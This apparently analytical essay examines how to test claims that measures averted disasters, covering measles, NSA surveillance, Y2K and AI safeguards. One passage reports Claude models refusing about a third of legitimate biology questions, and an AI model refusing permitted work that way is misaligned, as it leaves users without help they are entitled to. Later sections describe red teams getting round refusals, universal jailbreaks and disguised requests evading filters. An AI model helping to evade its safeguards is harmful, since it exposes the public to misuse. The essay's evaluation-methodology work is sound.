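The United States declared measles eliminated in 2000. The share of children starting school with both doses fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to KSL. Confirmed cases rose to 2,289 in 2025 and had reached 6,039 by November 24, 2026, according to Libnanews' *Rougeole* (2026). The country had lost its elimination status a week earlier, which happens when one chain of infection lasts at least 12 months. Mexico and Bolivia also lost theirs in November, as the United Kingdom, Spain, Austria and others had earlier in the year.

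A fall of 2.8 percentage points in coverage could cause this because, with two doses that work in 97% of children, it raises the unprotected share of each school intake by more than a third, from 7.7% to 10.4%. If one case would infect 12 people in a population with no immunity, as in the earlier example, it would now infect 1.2 people instead of 0.9, and outbreaks that used to die out would grow. By contrast, the calculation for the million births would predict only about 3% fewer deaths averted. The infection figures are simplified, since national averages hide communities where far fewer children are vaccinated. An outbreak centred on Spartanburg County, South Carolina, reached nearly 1,000 cases.

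Global measles deaths have not risen along with these outbreaks. Africanews reports that 59 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks in 2025, including 11 that had previously eliminated measles. WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026) puts deaths that year at 72,000, the lowest on record. Deaths can be low despite many outbreaks because worldwide infections are still far below their level in 2000, and a child who catches measles in a rich country is very unlikely to die of it. The number of outbreaks is therefore a poor guide to the number of deaths.

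Outbreaks also provide a little new evidence about fatality. When the CDC had confirmed 5,182 American cases in 2026, state officials had reported at least eight deaths, or about 1.5 per 1,000 cases, which is within the CDC's usual range of one to three. But the CDC recognised only four deaths, or about 0.8 per 1,000, and federal and state officials are arguing over what counts as a measles death. Using the CDC's count halves the fatality rate, and would halve an estimate of the deaths that measles vaccine averts in the United States. Chance could also easily have produced four or fourteen deaths instead of eight, and the true rate is lower because some mild cases are never reported.

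Measles outbreaks in the United States support the claim that vaccination prevents measles, but a few thousand cases in a mostly immune country can't confirm an estimate of 93.7 million deaths averted. Shattock and colleagues checked their results against earlier studies, but those studies were narrower uses of the same models, so agreement was likely. In a stricter test, modellers would publish how many cases they expect in each state or country at its current vaccination coverage, and health departments would compare those forecasts with the cases they find. Falling coverage makes such a test possible.

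## Testing a claim that a catastrophe was averted

Measles returns within a few years when vaccination falls, so modellers can check their claims about the harm vaccination averted against new outbreaks. Someone who claims to have averted a rarer disaster often has no evidence except the years without one.

### How little quiet years prove

Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a new safeguard is claimed to cut that to 1%. Ten years then pass without a disaster. The chance of this is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, if the safeguard works as claimed, and 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, if it does nothing. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a *likelihood ratio* of 1.11, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the first explanation over the second.

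The ratio multiplies the odds a person gave before seeing the evidence. Someone who thought the safeguard was as likely to work as not had odds of 1 to 1. Ten quiet years raise those odds to 1.11 to 1, which moves the probability from 50% to 53%. A ratio of 10 would raise the probability to 91%, but reaching it takes about 227 quiet years. A single disaster would halve the odds, because a disaster is twice as likely if the safeguard does nothing, and it would take about 68 quiet years to offset that.

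The number of quiet years needed depends mostly on how much risk the safeguard removes. A cut in yearly risk from 10% to 1% needs 25 quiet years to reach a likelihood ratio of 10, while a cut from 50% to 1% needs four. A claim to have removed a large yearly risk is also easier to check against the years before the safeguard. If the risk had been 50% a year, ten unprotected years would have had about five disasters on average and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of none. If it had been 2%, those ten years would probably have been quiet anyway.

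All of this assumes everyone accepts the 2%. If a sceptic says the yearly risk was always 1%, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however long the record gets, as with the pool fence.

Many similar sites can together build up the needed years of experience faster than one site can. If 227 factories installed the same safeguard, they would have 227 factory-years of experience after one year, provided that their accidents were independent. A national power grid has no such group, and the companies that train frontier AI models are too few and too alike to make a good one.

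### Fifty-four foiled plots

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the US government. The documents showed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records listed which numbers called each other and when, but not what anyone said. A separate programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, collected the contents of emails and calls of foreigners abroad.

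Officials defended the NSA's bulk surveillance programmes by citing a count of successes. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014), a study from the New America Foundation think tank, collected their statements. President Obama spoke of "at least 50 threats" averted. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said the programmes had provided leads that helped prevent "over 50 potential terrorist events". Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee, said they had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times. By late July, a CBS presenter credited the NSA with stopping 56 terror plots.

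The intelligence agencies' own list was more modest, with 54 counterterrorism events in which one of the two programmes had "contributed to a success story". The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch whose members could read the classified files, examined the events that involved phone records. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) and the New America study show how the claim shrank as people asked more specific questions.

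| Question | Events left |
|---|---|
| How many events did the agencies list for the two programmes? | 54 |
| How many had a link to the United States? | 13 |
| In how many of those did the NSA use the phone records? | 12 |
| In how many did the records add or confirm details about a suspect or plot? | 7 |
| In how many did they arguably help to identify an unknown suspect? | 1 |
| In how many did they directly help to uncover or disrupt a plot? | 0 |

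In the other five of the 12 events, the records indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts. This can save investigators from following a false lead, but it doesn't stop an attack on the United States.

The one suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver who sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a terrorist group in Somalia. He was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway, since it had investigated him before and his phone number was already linked to other open cases. Officials had also argued that the phone records saved time, but Bergen and colleagues found that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before wiretapping him.

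Whether a plot would have failed anyway depends on which safeguard we imagine removing. In September 2009 Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver and planned to bomb the New York subway, emailed an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan for advice on mixing explosives. The NSA was monitoring the courier and alerted the FBI, whose agents followed Zazi to New York. He learned they were watching him, dropped the plan and flew home, where agents arrested him a week later.

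The phone records' only concrete contribution was a previously unknown number for an accomplice whom the FBI already suspected. The plot would almost certainly have failed without them, but it might have succeeded without the intercepted emails. Bergen and colleagues point out, however, that British intelligence had linked the courier's email address to al-Qaeda about five months earlier, so an ordinary warrant for that address could have produced the same emails. The case is therefore good evidence for the value of reading a known terrorist's email, but very little evidence for the value of collecting everyone's phone records.

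The list of successes also included a plot to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. One of the men had scouted the building and written a one-page report on it, which the government itself later called "rudimentary and of limited use". Counting this as an attack averted assumes that the men would otherwise have carried it out.

New America listed 225 people whom the US had charged with terrorism since the September 11 attacks, or who had died before they could be charged, and looked for what had started each investigation. Tips from families and communities started the investigations of 40 people, and informants started those of 36. NSA surveillance of any kind started those of 17, or 7.5%. Ten of the 17 fell under Section 702, and four were investigated because of phone records, all in Moalin's case.

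For 62 of the 225 people, public records did not show what had started the investigation. If all of those investigations had begun with the NSA, the NSA's share would rise to 35%, so the study can't rule out a much larger role for surveillance as a whole. The government has sometimes hidden how a case began, although Bergen and colleagues think it was unlikely to hide successes while fighting to keep the programmes. The list also omits most plots abroad, which made up 41 of the 54 events. A review in Lawfare, a national security publication, called the study "fatally flawed".

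The board's work is firmer evidence against the phone records programme. Its members saw the secret files on a dozen cases that the government had chosen as successes, and found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Their report did not assess the email programme, which they left for later. Geoffrey Stone, a law professor on a separate White House review panel, described the difference in value between the two programmes as "night and day".

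Some officials told the board that the phone records were like a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet. The board replied that there had already been terrorist plots. The programme gave no advance warning of the subway plot, the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square. Three misses are not many, but they are more informative than three years without a plot, because in each case the programme should have given a warning.

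Officials also argued that the programme could have prevented the September 11 attacks. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000, and the NSA heard the calls but didn't know where they came from. The board answered that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies only for records of calls to that number. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a visa to enter the United States but failed to put him on a watchlist.

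### The millennium bug

The board could at least read a file on each plot, but the claim about the millennium bug, or Y2K (short for "year 2000"), concerned breakdowns across whole countries, none of which occurred. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so some computers would mistake 2000 for 1900. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) recalls fears of power cuts, failed water supplies and lost bank records.

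Even the cost of Y2K preparations is uncertain. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) gives an estimate of $100 billion for the United States and cites worldwide figures of $320 billion and $500 billion. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) put worldwide private spending at $200 billion.

The best evidence that the Y2K repairs prevented harm comes from faults that engineers found beforehand. Thomas, who led Deloitte Consulting's international work on the bug in the mid-1990s, wrote in the Gulf Times that 10% of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Visa asked banks to stop issuing such cards and threatened them with fines of up to £10,000 a month until they corrected their systems. Engineers also found faults in computers that controlled factories and oil platforms, and one in Britain's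 Rapier anti-aircraft missile system that would have stopped it from firing.

We know that faults like these would have made something go wrong, but the harm that would have followed is much harder to estimate. A shop whose card machine failed might have lost a day's sales or asked its customers to pay cash.

The faults that occurred in 2000 were minor. The Senate committee lists delayed Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, problems with emergency phone lines in several places, a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. It also says the full extent will probably never be known, because companies and countries had no reason to report a fault they could quietly fix. On an official website, 32 countries reported no incidents, though reliable news services had reported many there. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee,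 said in the Deseret News article *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, "We had more problems overseas than the press reported".

**The sceptics' case.** The economist John Quiggin accepts that Y2K repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but thinks most of the money was wasted. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) gives two main reasons. First, Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern Europe did little or nothing, yet neither suffered noticeably. Second, the consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to happen during 1999, as companies entered their 2000 financial year, and only 10% on January 1. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin argues that the best estimate of such failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. He concludes that most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

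The first argument is better. Observing no critical failures in 1999 is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number as high as three, and Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six more from 2000 onward. Five or six critical failures would fall far short of the collapse of society, but a government might well pay to avoid them. The inference also assumes that failures are independent, but people feared that one would set off others.

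Countries that seemed to do nothing about the Y2K bug were not a clean comparison, because foreign companies had done some of the work for them. According to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, Motorola used part of its $225 million budget to help Asian suppliers find flaws, and paid overtime for support that kept paging and radio networks running in Italy. The Senate committee adds that many countries did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, by setting computer clocks back, switching to manual operation or keeping extra staff on standby.

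Those who started late also had an easier job. The Cooperation Center reports that fixing a line of code in business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and only a few cents by the end. By then the early starters had worked out which embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and power stations, needed attention.

These replies explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. The Cooperation Center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. If Sweden paid $1.50 for each line it repaired and Bulgaria paid 3 cents (an assumption that favours the engineers), Bulgaria repaired about a third as much code per system as Sweden. Bulgaria still escaped serious trouble, so much of Sweden's work was probably not needed to avoid a disaster, though it may have prevented many smaller faults. The last-minute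 measures the Senate committee describes also support Quiggin's argument, since setting back a clock is much cheaper than rewriting a program.

Failed predictions count against the more alarming version of the claim. In *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that most people expected large organisations in English-speaking countries to be ready and the results elsewhere to be dire. Governments withdrew non-essential embassy staff and warned travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia, but nothing serious happened there. John Hamre, the US deputy defense secretary, said afterwards that officials might have wrongly assumed that the rest of the world used computers the way American businesses did.

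In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail because of the Y2K bug. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered that forecast to 0.001%, at least two thousand times less, but organisations had probably spent most of their Y2K money by then.

The Senate committee concluded that the effort was justified because testimony in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the risk was real. That may be a fair judgement of decisions made when the 2–3% figure was current, but it doesn't show that the spending averted a catastrophe. Likewise, a family may have been right to buy fire insurance, but that doesn't mean the insurance kept their house from burning down. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the repairs prevented a great many faults, most of which people could have fixed within days.

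Quiggin complains that neither Australia nor the United States compared the costs with the benefits. Organisations could have collected the evidence cheaply by keeping unrepaired copies of a random sample of their systems, setting the clocks forward, and recording how many failed, how badly, and how long each took to fix.

### Five tests

Both cases suggest questions to ask of anyone who says that a measure averted a disaster.

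1. *Did the harm occur before the measure?* If it did, there is a rate to compare with. If it never did, the size of the danger is itself a guess.
2. *Is the mechanism known?* A test showed how a card machine would fail in 2000. Officials could also explain how phone records might expose a plot, so passing this test only makes a claim plausible.
3. *Is there an untreated comparison?* It may be a country that made few repairs, or an investigation that reached the same result without the safeguard. The analyst must also check whether the untreated group received some help, as Italy did.
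4. *Can an outsider see the records?* A judge who upheld the phone records programme in December 2013 reasoned that giving examples would disclose intelligence methods. The oversight board got round this by reading the files in secret and publishing its findings, which is a workable arrangement for companies with secrets too.
5. *Did anyone make a prediction beforehand?* It must be one that would come out differently if the measure did nothing. The Cooperation Center correctly forecast from September 1999 that there would be few serious disruptions. The sceptics forecast the same thing for the opposite reason, so the result could not tell them apart, whereas the forecasts about unprepared countries could.

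| Claim | Harm seen before? | Mechanism known? | Untreated comparison? | Records open? | Prediction beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs after pilots' hazard reports prevented crashes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, with names removed | No |
| Backup systems kept faulty reactors from core damage | Once, at Three Mile Island | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI developers' bans and refusals averted harm | Some fraud and data theft | Partly, as users may go elsewhere | No | Very few | No |
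| Ransomware warnings saved $9 billion | Yes | Yes | Possible, but not published | No | No |
| US air pollution controls averted 205,000 deaths in 1990 | Yes | Partly | Partly, between counties | Mostly | No |
| Measles vaccine averted tens of millions of deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly, as outbreaks follow falling coverage |
| COVID-19 vaccines averted 14–20 million deaths in a year | Yes | Yes | Partly, as healthier people chose vaccination | Partly, as many deaths went unregistered | No |
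| NSA phone records helped stop terrorist attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the FBI mostly had the same information | Only to the board | No |
| Y2K repairs prevented widespread breakdown | Minor faults only | Yes | Partly, and it did little worse | Few | Yes, and it failed |

Adding up the yeses would be misleading, because a comparison can refute a claim as well as support it. The phone records programme had a better comparison than most of the others, and that comparison refuted the claim made for it. A claim with several noes may still be true. Nobody would run a reactor without backup systems as a test, but the engineering case for them is still strong.

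The first and third tests may be impossible to pass for a catastrophe that has never happened. Almost any company or agency can pass the last two by letting an outsider read its files and by writing down, before a safeguard starts, what it expects to see if the safeguard fails.

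## Measuring what AI safeguards change

An AI developer trying to show that it prevented a catastrophe has no past catastrophes to compare with. It can measure in advance how much its model would help someone do harm, how much of that help a safeguard removes, and how often the safeguard fails. It can then use a risk model to combine these measurements with expert guesses about things nobody can measure, such as how many people will try to do harm.

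### Does the model help at all?

A safeguard can only remove help that the model would otherwise give. Researchers call that help *uplift*, meaning how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. If 5 people in 100 would succeed with either an ordinary internet connection or a chatbot without safeguards, even a perfect filter on the chatbot would avert no harm.

Researchers measure uplift by giving a model to some people, chosen at random, and withholding it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them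 could search the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people completed the tasks that the trial could also easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

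People who had the models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the figure was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. So if 100 people would succeed without AI, an unguarded model would add about 32 successes, which is the most a safeguard could avert. At the top of the interval, a safeguard could avert up to 135. At the bottom, the model would reduce successes by about 31, so a safeguard that kept people from using it would help them succeed.

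These figures apply to novices using mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst case. The trial also held the number of attempts fixed, because researchers paid people to take part. A chatbot could increase harm by encouraging more people to start dangerous projects, even if it made none of them more likely to succeed, and this design could not detect that effect.

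Models of the same period helped far more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study was small, with 10 people answering the written questions and 47 doing the programming tasks, but the lowest plausible figure was still 2.63. The gap probably exists because laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching and doing. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. If a lack of hands-on skill stops most people, a filter that blocks expert advice may withhold a great deal of knowledge and avert little harm.

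### Guarded and unguarded versions side by side

To measure a safeguard, a trial needs three groups: one with no AI, one with the unguarded model and one with the guarded model. The difference between the unguarded and guarded groups is the harm the safeguard averts. If the guarded group still does better than the group without AI, that difference is the uplift the safeguard did not prevent.

Hong and colleagues had no group using a model with safeguards, so their result is an upper limit on what a safeguard could do. Zhang and colleagues had no unguarded group for comparison, but 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses despite the models' safeguards. This suggests the safeguards of the time blocked little, although it relies on novices' own reports. The two studies' tasks were too different to subtract one result from the other.

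A three-group trial in a laboratory would be expensive. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI and 1.4 times as many succeed with the model, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The 2025 trial had about 76 per group, and each participant could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory.

A less expensive method is for developers to send the same questions to guarded and unguarded versions and compare the answers. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, did something similar with biology questions and found that it is easy to credit the wrong safeguard. His test used sets of questions on the same topic, some harmless and some that raise concerns about misuse, and scored each system by the gap between how often it intervened on the risky questions and on the harmless ones. He added separate checking programs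 to existing models and tried six combinations. The two that passed both used Anthropic's Claude Opus, whose own refusals had already produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points. One added checker reduced that gap by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged. A company selling either checker could have cited the final score and credited its product with a gap that came from the model's own refusals.

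Mahato also measured how safeguards affect legitimate users. On a benchmark of legitimate biology questions, two Claude models refused about a third, while Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. In a later test with 104 new pairs of questions, the two passing combinations still distinguished risky questions from harmless ones. He had set a limit of 20% for interventions on harmless questions, but the combinations may have intervened on as many as 52% and 41% of them.

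### Randomising a safeguard against common harms

For frequent and moderate harms such as fraud, a developer can test a new filter by switching it on for a random half of its users' accounts and comparing the harm from each half. The developer has to measure that harm independently of the filter, for example from victims' reports, because a count of blocks only shows that the filter is running.

A trial can overstate the harm a filter averts if the filter drives fraudsters to unfiltered accounts. In an invented trial with a million accounts in each half, victims report 400 frauds from the unfiltered accounts and 300 from the filtered ones. This suggests that the filter averted 100 frauds, or between about 50 and 150 allowing for chance. But the counts would be the same if each half would have produced 350 frauds without the filter, and the filter drove 50 fraudsters to open new accounts that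 were assigned to the unfiltered half. The total would then be 700 with or without the filter.

Randomising by country instead of by account makes this kind of displacement harder. A developer that plans to release the filter everywhere can randomise the order in which countries get it and use the later ones as the comparison for a few months. Fraudsters who move to a rival's chatbot would still go uncounted.

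The method leaves the unfiltered half with less protection. This is easier to defend when the filter is new and its value is unknown than when the developer switches off an existing one. The method can't show whether a filter protects against catastrophe, because there would almost certainly be no catastrophe in either half, however good the filter was.

### Planting known cases

Planted tests could show whether a developer's monitors are working, and they can also measure how much a filter misses. Experts write requests that the safeguard should stop, send them from ordinary-looking accounts, and count how many get through. If the safeguard stops 950 of 1,000 requests, its detection rate is 95%, give or take about 1.5 percentage points.

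A count of interceptions can be combined with the filter's detection rate to estimate how many dangerous conversations got through. If reviewers confirm 95 dangerous conversations among those the filter blocked, and the filter catches 95% of such conversations, there were about 100 in all and five got through. But people trying to evade a filter may disguise their requests better than the staff who write the tests. If the filter catches only half of the real ones, the same 95 interceptions imply 190 dangerous conversations, of which 95 got through. Planted tests should include disguises that have worked before, and people outside the team that built the filter should write some of the tests.

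Researchers can also use planted cases to test graders, the AI models that developers often use to judge whether another model's answer contains anything dangerous. Mahato added material to answers or removed it, then checked whether the graders' scores moved in the right direction. None of the three families of grader met the standard he had set in advance. He therefore claims only that some systems intervene more often on risky questions, not that they removed dangerous content from the answers or reduced the risk of a biological attack.

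### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a safeguard passes every test. How much this proves depends on the number of tests and on how rare the failure is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for the sets of harmful prompts that developers use. If a model gives no harmful answer in *n* independent tests, the highest failure rate consistent with that at the 95% level is

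1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

A perfect score on one widely used set of 520 prompts shows only that the failure rate is below 0.57%. Out of a hypothetical million such requests, up to 5,700 could still get harmful answers.

The number of tests needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. Kaur imagines a regulator who has no initial view on whether a model is safe and thinks releasing an unsafe one would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of safety. Reaching that ratio takes 914 tests without a failure when the choice is between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, and about 92,000 when it is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000.

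These figures assume independent tests, but many prompts are rewordings of one another. If the 520 prompts were made up of groups of 25 rewordings, with mildly correlated results within each group, they would provide only about as much information as 150 independent prompts.

Kaur still sees value in testing. A few hundred prompts are enough for common failures, and skilled attackers can reveal much more with fewer attempts. Suppose a team would break a weak safeguard 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the likelihood ratio in favour of the strong safeguard is 9, about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts give when the failure rate in question is 1 in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one test, even if the team tried a hundred tricks, because each trick depended on what the team learned from the last.

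The 90% figure needs evidence, which a developer can get by testing the team on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Scientists call this a positive control. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguard is strong or the team is weak. Kaur says that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

### A model of attempts, success and delay

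*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn such tests into an estimate of risk. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example covers misuse of a hypothetical chatbot by people who act alone, have little experience and less than $30,000, and spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

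The safeguards in this example make answers to harmful requests slower to get, but not impossible, because the user has to find a way around each refusal. Paid attackers, known as a *red team*, try to get answers to a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. Banning the attackers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer lets them continue and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

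The yearly risk is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone succeeds after working for a time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the share of people who work for that long. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates *R* for three worlds: no chatbot, an unguarded chatbot and a guarded one. For the guarded one, it stretches the time axis. If someone would reach a 2% chance of success after a hundred days with the unguarded chatbot, and getting round the safeguards takes another hundred, they reach 2% after two hundred.

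In an invented example, ten people a year make an attempt, each gives up after ten months, and a successful attempt kills 1,000 people. Without safeguards, each person sends the chatbot one request per working day. Getting around the safeguards takes an extra day per request, so progress is half as fast.

| World | Chance of success per month of work | Chance over ten months | Expected deaths a year |
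|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.1% | 1% | 100 |
| Unguarded chatbot | 0.4% | 4% | 400 |
| Guarded chatbot | 0.2% | 2% | 200 |

To judge whether the chatbot is safe to release, Clymer and colleagues compare the guarded chatbot with no chatbot, which here gives 100 extra deaths a year. The harm that the safeguards avert is the difference between the unguarded and guarded chatbots, which is 200 deaths a year. A developer could truthfully announce that its safeguards avert 200 deaths a year while its chatbot was still adding 100.

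The estimate of deaths averted needs an upper limit. If getting round the safeguards took nine days per request, the formula would put the guarded chatbot's users at 0.04% a month, lower than the figure for people with no chatbot. Real attackers would give up on the chatbot and go back to the internet, so the safeguards could avert at most 300 deaths in this example.

### Measured inputs and judged ones

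The next table doubles one input at a time in the invented example.

| Input | Where it comes from | Deaths averted if it doubles (originally 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Expert judgement | 400 |
| Deaths per success | Expert judgement | 400 |
| Months people spend before giving up | Expert judgement | 400 |
| Chance of success with the unguarded chatbot | Capability tests, interpreted by experts | 400 |
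| Requests per working day | Capability tests, interpreted by experts | 267 |
| Time to get round the safeguards | Red-team tests, with expert judgement about illegal ways to evade a ban | 267 |
| Chance of success with no chatbot | Expert judgement | 200 |

Developers can measure the time it takes to get round their safeguards better than any other input, but doubling that time changes the estimate of deaths averted by only a third. Doubling any one of four other inputs doubles the estimate, and three of those four rest on expert judgement alone. A developer could therefore test its safeguards twice as thoroughly and hardly narrow the estimate.

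Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and they admit that some of its assumptions are false. They compensate with cautious assumptions, such as more attempts than they expect. That is sensible when deciding whether to release a model, but it inflates any estimate of harm averted, just as cautious assumptions about air pollution would have inflated the estimated benefits of the Clean Air Act. A developer should use best estimates when claiming harm averted, even if it has already published cautious ones for the release decision.

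*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to collect the judgements, in which a panel of experts investigates a question, discusses it, and gives estimates with confidence intervals. Analysts then combine the estimates. The nuclear industry also uses expert panels for numbers it can't observe. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested professional forecasters and AI models that imitate experts as substitutes for subject experts. Some worried that using AI models this way is new and lacks empirical support. Earlier work has found AI-generated estimates informative but unreliable in some respects.

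The laboratory trial provided a rare test of such judgements. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its results. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. People with strong forecasting records came closest to these completion rates, predicting 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. However, the virologists' figures imply that AI multiplies success by about 1.3, which is nearer to the trial's pooled estimate of uplift than the forecasters' 2. Expertise may improve estimates of some inputs and worsen estimates of others, which is a reason to ask for each one separately.

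Experts overestimated how much AI models would help novices with lab work, but they underestimated how well models would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of the experts and forecasters it surveyed thought no AI model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

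The same survey produced something close to an estimate of harm averted. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That would rise to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It would fall to 0.4% if governments also required developers to keep their models closed and resistant to misuse, and required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. In that scenario, the measures would avert at least 850 expected deaths a year (0.85% of 100,000), but part of the reduction would come from DNA screening. The estimate also assumes that AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, whereas very few people in the 2025 trial showed that level of skill even on simpler tasks.

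### Where checking ends

Every number in that survey is a judgement. Later events are unlikely to confirm or refute it soon, because the risk is so small that years without an attack would not settle it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with cyberattacks, where experts can draw on decades of breach reports. The rate of attempted sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero, so experts have to reason about attacks that nobody has made.

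*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined bombing in Atlanta, specified down to the street corner, the radioactive material and the wind direction. The paper proposes doing the same for AI, with one group writing detailed scenarios and another estimating how likely and how costly each would be. Detailed scenarios could improve estimates of damage, because an insurer knows, for example, what it has insured near that corner. They help much less with estimating likelihood, and the method can't produce estimates for disasters that nobody has imagined.

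Measured inputs go out of date because attackers learn. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red teams to keep working after release. They also simulate what happens if someone publishes a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets past all the safeguards. The simulated risk passes the limit three months after publication, so a developer that reacts within one month is in time. This result depends on the example's invented settings and on the assumption that attacks take months to prepare. Clymer and colleagues leave faster attacks as an open problem.

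*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, change the baseline. If the invented example included an open model that gave attackers a 0.3% chance of success per month, they would prefer it to the guarded chatbot, which gives 0.2%, and 300 people a year would die instead of 200. The safeguards would then avert 100 deaths, half the earlier figure, although the red team's measurements had not changed. If an open model reached 0.4% four months after the guarded chatbot's release (also invented), the safeguards would avert nothing from then on. The developer could claim a few months of protection, and any further credit would depend on safeguards for its next, more capable model. It could check this estimate by testing the best open model on the same tasks and publishing both results. The experts' 0.4% also depended on open models, because the experts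 assumed that the most capable models would be closed.

The remaining obstacle is that developers hold most of the data. Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Ordinary messages are not attacks, so this doesn't show that the test prompts are unrealistic attacks. Checking that would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Developers presumably have many examples in their logs.

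Developers also publish little of what they measure. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and tests. Outsiders who run their own tests depend on access to the models. Mahato planned to repeat his experiment on another company's model, but it became unavailable before he could collect any results. An outside examiner with access to the developer's records could check the red team's times, the detection rate on planted cases and the results of positive controls. Those records don't include the number of people who would have attempted an attack, because a blocked request rarely shows what its sender would have done next.

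## Publishing the record, and whether it earns support

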